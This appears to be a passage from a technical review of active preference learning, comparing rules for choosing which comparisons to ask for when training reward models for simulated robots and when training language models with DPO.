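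With active selection, the most accurate alternative, last-layer sampling, took 780 minutes of computation, compared with 12 for the subspace method. With random questions, the subspace method took about 10 minutes. It may therefore be a good choice even for developers who don't plan to choose questions actively.

#### When the same uncertainty leads to different questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with ensemble-style disagreement and with entropy sampling. Averaged over the 12 tasks, neither rule beat random selection with either the subspace method or last-layer sampling. With the subspace method, disagreement did much worse than random selection on two tasks, one with recordings of a person controlling the pen-twirling hand and one with a large maze, and these account for much of its poor average.

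All the rules estimated uncertainty the same way, so the difference comes from how they used the estimates. One possible reason is that disagreement, as the paper defines it, depends only on which clip each sampled network predicts will win, not on how confident the prediction is. Two networks that give the first clip a 51% and a 49% chance of winning therefore count as disagreeing completely, as do two that give it 99% and 1%. The expected information gain is about 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.92 bits for the second. A rule that scores both pairs the same may use many of its 60 queries on near-ties.

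The uncertainty estimates can also be at fault. With expected information gain as the selection rule throughout, active selection helped the ensemble considerably but didn't help dropout at all. If either the rule or the uncertainty estimate isn't good enough, chosen questions can be no better than random ones.

A well-calibrated model also doesn't guarantee better questions. When a calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, for example, it is right 80% of the time. On one walking task, the subspace method had the lowest average calibration error of the five methods, yet it gained little from active selection overall. A model that predicts 90% of all pairs correctly and gives every prediction a probability of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions provide no reason to ask about one pair instead of another.

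The subspace method also depends on settings for how noisy the answers are and how far the weights may move. With poor settings, its predictions improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse, or barely improved at all. Finding good settings for a real person would use up some of the 60 answers.

#### Little difference in behaviour

The researchers then used each reward model to label the recordings and trained a policy on the result. Despite the large differences in prediction, the policies had similar returns and did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

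A policy trained on an expert's recordings can do well by copying them and ignoring the reward, which would make the test too easy. To check for this, the researchers trained policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these policies performed at the lower end, so the reward did matter, but even the weaker reward models were good enough. A developer who only wanted a good policy for these tasks would have gained little from asking better questions.

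#### Human answers

One test used answers that other researchers had crowdsourced from people. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and active selection did not outperform random selection with any of them.

The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences. Suppose half of them like a fast walk and the other half a steady one. A model that treats them as one person would give a fast clip a 50% chance of being preferred to a steady one, and no choice of questions would improve that prediction. The subspace method is designed for one person at a time, so the researchers leave several annotators to future work.

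Other possible explanations are that people judge a robot by qualities the simulated reward doesn't include, or that they often can't tell the clips apart. Either would make their answers harder to predict even if they all had the same preferences. Having one person answer all 60 queries could help to separate these causes. The crowdsourced answers show only that gains with a simulated annotator didn't carry over to this group of people.

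The researchers ran two further tests with more realistic robot data, but neither used human comparisons. In one, they paired successful attempts by real robot arms with failed ones and always labelled the successful attempt as better. The subspace method and last-layer sampling learned best on the three tasks. In the other, the reward model worked from images. Active selection with the subspace method looked better than random selection overall, but the result varied across the three tasks. Every model had also learned from 150 answers before selection began.

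### Counting the unknowns

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how many questions a system needs. The networks in the D4RL tests had over 4,000 weights each but learned to make useful predictions from 68 answers. The simulated wearable device had only eight outcomes but needed over 400 queries. Many of a network's weights have overlapping effects, and the subspace method did well while adjusting only 200 combinations of them. The wearable device's users, by contrast, had reward functions that could curve differently in every part of an eight-dimensional space.

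Much of the difference also comes from the tests. For the wearable device, the system had to correctly predict 90% of a set of comparisons that included many near-ties. The D4RL tests had no such threshold and used pairs drawn at random from the recordings. On clearer comparisons, boundary lookahead needed about 50 queries, which is close to the budget in the D4RL tests.

Random selection also differed between the studies. In the wearable device study, the random questions covered the whole range of settings, including many that a sensible designer might have ruled out. In the D4RL tests, they used recordings that often showed fairly competent behaviour. An efficiency gain of 2.3 in one study and a difference of 0.12 in the area under a curve in the other can't be put on a common scale, so they don't show that choosing questions works better for wearable devices than for neural networks.

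Comparisons within a study are more reliable. The wearable-device simulation used the same selection rule, mutual information, at every size, and the rule's advantage over random selection disappeared as the number of settings and outcomes grew. Researchers could test whether the number of preferences to be learned was responsible by giving the system an accurate model of the body from the start and then adding one outcome at a time. If mutual information still fell behind random selection, the problem would be how it explores a large space of preferences; otherwise, it would be its predictions of how the body responds.

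## Results with language models

A language model can write many responses to the same prompt, so a developer who collects only one comparison per prompt has to decide which two responses to show. Thirty responses form 435 pairs. In DPO, the person's answer shows which response they prefer, and the pair then becomes a training example that teaches the policy to favour the winner over the loser. A pair can be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other.

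Among the eight selection rules that Shen and colleagues tested, entropy sampling picks near-ties, while the maximum-difference rule picks pairs with the widest predicted gap in reward. An early study of active selection for DPO, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), combined entropy with selection for wide gaps. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty with small networks on top of a frozen language model. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes rules such as Muldrew and colleagues' as heuristics. Later, larger studies comparing such rules with random selection have had conflicting results.

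### Choosing among thirty models' responses

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways to choose a pair of responses. Thirty freely available language models each responded to about 60,000 prompts. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, so the quality of their responses varied widely. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. The active rules used these estimates to choose one pair per prompt, and the ensemble learned from the resulting preferences after every 64 prompts.

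A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, simulated the annotator. It scored responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the response with the higher average won. In a separate check, the model's choices agreed with human judgements 62.7% of the time.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on each set of pairs with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, and general quality as rated by a judge. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2.

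#### How the rules choose

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which a system repeatedly compares two options at a time to find the best one. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) pairs the winners of two rounds of Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest. InfoMax picks the pair whose result is hardest to predict, given the uncertainty in the rewards.

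Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that select pairs of responses with a wide gap in quality. The rules are based on an earlier hypothesis that this gap matters more for training than how good either response is.

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the highest. It then draws again and picks the lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the highest plausible reward of one response minus the lowest plausible reward of another, and picks the pair for which this difference is largest.

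Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for three responses:

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

All three bandit rules compare A with B, because only those two could be the best. DeltaUCB compares B with C, whose rewards could differ by as much as 4.5. DRTS compares A with C about 73% of the time, B with C 25% of the time, and A with B only 2% of the time. Both new rules still include the uncertain response B, but they usually pair it with C, which is probably much worse.

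#### Results for the policy and the reward model

The other four methods don't use the ensemble. One picks a random pair. The UltraFeedback method, named after the dataset that supplied the prompts, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and always labels the larger model's response the winner, so it needs no judge. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the winner and the loser, and gains are relative to the model before training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

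| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Gap | Policy's gain after DPO | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
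| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The bandit rules produced worse policies than random selection. DTS chose winners with an average score of 4.86, but its losers averaged 4.58. DRTS paired winners averaging 4.75 with losers averaging 1.97. With either of the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, at least a sixfold gain in efficiency. The gain was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

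DeltaQwen produced the best policy without any preference queries. On common tasks like these, a model's size predicts quality well enough to replace the annotator. Much of the new rules' gain in DPO may therefore come from pairing good responses with bad ones rather than from learning anything new about preferences. DeltaQwen would be of little use in a specialist field where the larger model isn't reliably better. It also produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn only to recognise the larger model's style, though the researchers didn't test this.

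#### How far the gains hold

When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains fell to +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. The reward models' average gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, almost the same as random selection in the main test. Tuning may explain part of the drop. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the best for each purpose, while random selection had no settings to tune, so the active rules' main results may include some luck.

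Much of the policies' improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that uses a judge. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain in the main test was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. DRTS and DeltaUCB also outperformed random selection after DPO on three other collections of prompts, with gains of 0.088 to 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random selection.

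The training method made more difference. Like DPO, IPO and SimPO train a policy directly on compared pairs, but they use different formulas.

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.137 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | +0.126 | +0.098 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.145 |

With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by about as much as results vary between runs. Random pairs with SimPO also produced a better policy than DRTS pairs with DPO. Random selection needed a large dataset to do this, so choosing pairs with wide gaps may still save queries. But a developer who tested only DPO would overestimate how much the choice of pairs matters.

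The saving also depends on earlier preference data. The 20 networks used features from a published reward model already trained on many comparisons. A developer starting in a new field might have no such model, which would make the first estimates of the gaps less reliable.

### Why near-ties and wide gaps suit different goals

As with the flats, a near-tie between responses with different strengths can show how much a person values each strength. A comparison with an obvious winner gives a reward model little information.

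DPO also has to move the policy in the right direction. At the start, when every implied reward difference is zero, training pushes the winner up and the loser down with a strength of 0.5, however different they are in quality. If the person picks the better response with probability p, the average push in its favour is

0.5 × p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = p − 0.5.

The table compares a near-tie with a wide gap under the Bradley–Terry model. The third column is the factor from the Fisher information.

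| True reward difference | Chance of picking the better response | p(1 − p) | Average push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.40 |

If the two pairs differ equally in their features, the near-tie provides almost three times as much information about the reward as the wide gap, but the wide gap pushes the policy eight times as strongly in the right direction. A developer who wants to predict every preference, as in Zhao and Jun's theory, may need the near-tie, while one who wants DPO to improve the policy quickly may do better with the wide gap.

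Noise can't fully explain Melikidze and colleagues' results, because their annotator always preferred the response it had scored higher. Even a correct label on a near-tie between two excellent responses makes the policy less likely to produce one of them, whereas a correct label on a pair with a wide gap in scores makes it less likely to produce a bad response. Melikidze and colleagues also suggest that wide gaps give a clearer training signal, but they didn't isolate this effect by varying only the gap.

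Their results also only partly support choosing near-ties to train reward models. InfoMax, which chose pairs with fairly small gaps, did slightly better than random selection on RewardBench 2, but by less than the researchers' threshold for a significant difference. DTS and MaxMinLCB chose pairs with even smaller gaps and did worse. They mostly compared strong responses with one another, so their training data contained few bad ones. Variety may matter more than closeness, which is consistent with the good result from random pairs.

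Shen and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. A reward model can learn from these comparisons, but DPO can't, because its reward formula includes a term that depends on the prompt and cancels only when both responses answer the same one.

### Choosing among one model's own responses

A developer can sample responses from the policy being trained instead of collecting them from many models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests active selection in this setting with four language models of up to seven billion parameters.

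Its selection rule adapts Muldrew and colleagues' method. It first estimates the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt by averaging their negative log probabilities, and keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implied rewards. Random selection draws pairs from the policy's responses without either step. Both methods use the same number of labels and training steps.

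The annotators included a weak reward model, a strong one, one specialised in safety, and several versions of GPT-5. Across 27 combinations of task, annotator and language model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each method. Random selection did better in all six combinations that used a version of GPT-5. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, on general instructions:

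| Annotator and judge | Win rate with random selection | Win rate with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the model before DPO, so active selection got almost nothing from its labels.

#### Fewer collapses for one model

Active selection gave steadier results for Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse on the harmlessness task. With the safety reward model as annotator, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points. The standard deviation was 15.9, which would be consistent with one collapse in three runs. Active selection left average accuracy almost unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The pattern was similar with the weak reward model.

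This protection wasn't reliable. On general instructions with the weak reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With the strong reward model on the same task, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with both methods. Each method had three runs, so these differences may be largely due to chance.

#### Cost and limits

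Cycles took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection, making them about 20.2 times as long. If one cycle covers a full batch of 64 pairs, the active rule adds less than three seconds per pair, but it did not consistently reduce the number of answers needed, so even that extra time was not justified.

The paper lists several limits. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and active selection might behave differently with much larger ones. The prompts came from only two public collections, neither of which tested programming or long reasoning. The paper also recommends studying more closely how the judge affects each selection method.

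It also tested only one active rule. Asghari and colleagues found a large gain from exploration, which suggests that other rules can work with fresh responses, at least with a simulated annotator and a separate reward model.

### Why the two studies disagree

The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selects for wide gaps, so gap size alone can't explain why Melikidze and colleagues found such a large advantage. The studies differ in several other ways.

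| | Melikidze and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | 30 models | Current policy |
| Measure of the gap | Separate reward ensemble | Policy's implied rewards |
| Choice of prompts | One pair for every prompt | Prompts with high-entropy responses |
| Policy training | After all pairs are chosen | As new pairs arrive |
| Main goal | Higher benchmark scores | Higher win rate without losing general ability |

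#### A pool with good and bad responses

Melikidze and colleagues tested the first difference, the pool, by running DRTS with fewer models.

| Models in the pool | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

DRTS lost most of its gain when the pool contained only the largest models, so the rule seems to need some bad responses to choose from. A pool of five large and five small models kept about four fifths of the gain with a third as many responses. The smaller pool also saves GPU time, since generating responses from all 30 models took about 600 hours, compared with 32 for selection.

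A single policy's responses are probably closer in quality than those of 30 different models, so a wide-gap rule would have less to choose from. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests instead that the policy's fresh responses are already good enough for random selection. It didn't test the same rule on a more varied pool, so its experiments don't directly support either explanation.

#### A gap the policy has already learned

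The two rules also measure the gap differently, which could matter just as much. When DPO begins, all implied reward differences are zero, so the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* cannot choose between pairs. Later, a wide implied gap may mean that the policy already ranks the pair correctly. If the implied difference is 2.2 and the order is correct, DPO gives the pair's update a weight of only 0.1, down from 0.5 at the start. A separate reward model can find a pair that differs greatly in quality but has nearly equal implied rewards under the policy, so the weight is still close to 0.5.

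A wide implied gap is useful if the policy has the order wrong, because the push is then 0.9. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule in *ActiveDPO* and suggest that this helps explain its uneven results. With a Llama model, the rule did well in the first round, when wide gaps were more likely to reveal mistakes, and badly later, when the policy already ranked most wide-gap pairs correctly.

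This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by running both measures of the gap on both kinds of pool. If the separate reward model also failed with a single policy's responses, the narrow pool would be the more likely cause.

### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

Some prompts produce useful pairs more often than others. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) rank prompts before anyone compares the responses. The policy generates five responses to each prompt, and a reward model predicts the chance that each one would beat each of the others. The preference variance is the average squared distance of these predictions from 50%. It is zero if all the responses are equally good and 0.25 if one response in every pair is certain to win.

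The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has low preference variance because the responses are nearly the same. A request for help hacking a computer can have high variance because some responses refuse and others comply.

Preference variance differs from the widest gap between any two responses. If four responses are equally good and one is terrible, the widest gap is large, but only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner. The variance is 0.1, less than half the maximum.

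Guo and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half, and the lowest-variance half. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.

| Language model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
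| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-variance prompts beat the random ones by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The same reward model chose the prompts and labelled the responses, so this test doesn't measure whether the method reduces the number of human answers needed.

In another test, choosing prompts by preference variance did better than choosing those with the widest gaps, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the same measure. Guo and colleagues say this lead grows when the reward model is less reliable. However, the lead on this measure was largest with the middle-sized of their three reward models, not the smallest.

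#### Training on a tenth of the prompts

Their most striking result comes from the existing labels in UltraFeedback. A policy trained on only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance had an adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for a policy trained on all of them. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as a synthetic dataset scored by a judge model.

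This test didn't include a random tenth of the prompts for comparison. Ji and colleagues' results suggested that extra data may bring little benefit in DPO even without careful selection. The test therefore shows that a small subset can be enough, but not how much of the saving comes from choosing prompts by their variance.

#### What the gradient bound implies

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the rule. They bound the size of the DPO update for a prompt by

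C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C depends on the model and the length of its responses. Reducing the variance to an eighth halves the bound. A low variance therefore rules out a large update, but a high variance doesn't guarantee one.

The variance in this formula comes from the policy's own implied preferences. At the start of DPO, these are 50% for every pair, so the bound is zero. Labels from an outside annotator still change the policy at that stage, so the bound can't apply to them then.

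A second bound uses the reward model's preferences, as the method does in practice, and adds several error terms. One is twice the largest difference between the policy's implied reward and the reward model's. The preference variance can't exceed 0.25, and this error term reaches 0.25 when the difference is only 0.125. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the rule than the theory is.

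### Choosing pairs by their effect on the policy

Lin and colleagues developed a rule that estimates which pairs would teach the current policy something new. A response's gradient describes how the policy's parameters would have to change to raise its implied reward. Write g for the difference between the gradients of the two responses. ActiveDPO picks the pair with the highest

score = √(gᵀV⁻¹g),

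where V records the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen. In the simplest case, g points along a single direction and has length 1. If V is 4 in that direction, the score is 0.5; if V is 1, the score is 1. The rule therefore prefers changes that earlier pairs have covered less. It resembles D-optimal design with gradients as the features, but it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so it has no built-in preference for near-ties.

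A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues use only the gradients of a small set of added weights and compress them to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because shorter responses tend to produce larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour those responses.

The experiments tested the method with three language models of two to seven billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the rule selected 50 of those pairs for comparison. A reward model trained on human preferences judged which response in each selected pair was better, and it also scored the final policies on 100 prompts.

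ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random selection or the selection rules from Muldrew et al. and Das et al. In one test with a larger model, the other methods had caught up by the final round. Muldrew et al.'s rule did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. The comparison with Das et al. doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because their method kept using the original model's responses while the others used new ones. The experiments also compare performance at equal budgets, so they don't measure an overall efficiency gain.

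Questions chosen for one model may work poorly for another. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example responses, then trained each version with DPO on three sets of preferences. One set produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A developer who reuses a chosen set of comparisons for a new model can test it against a random set of the same size to see whether it still helps.
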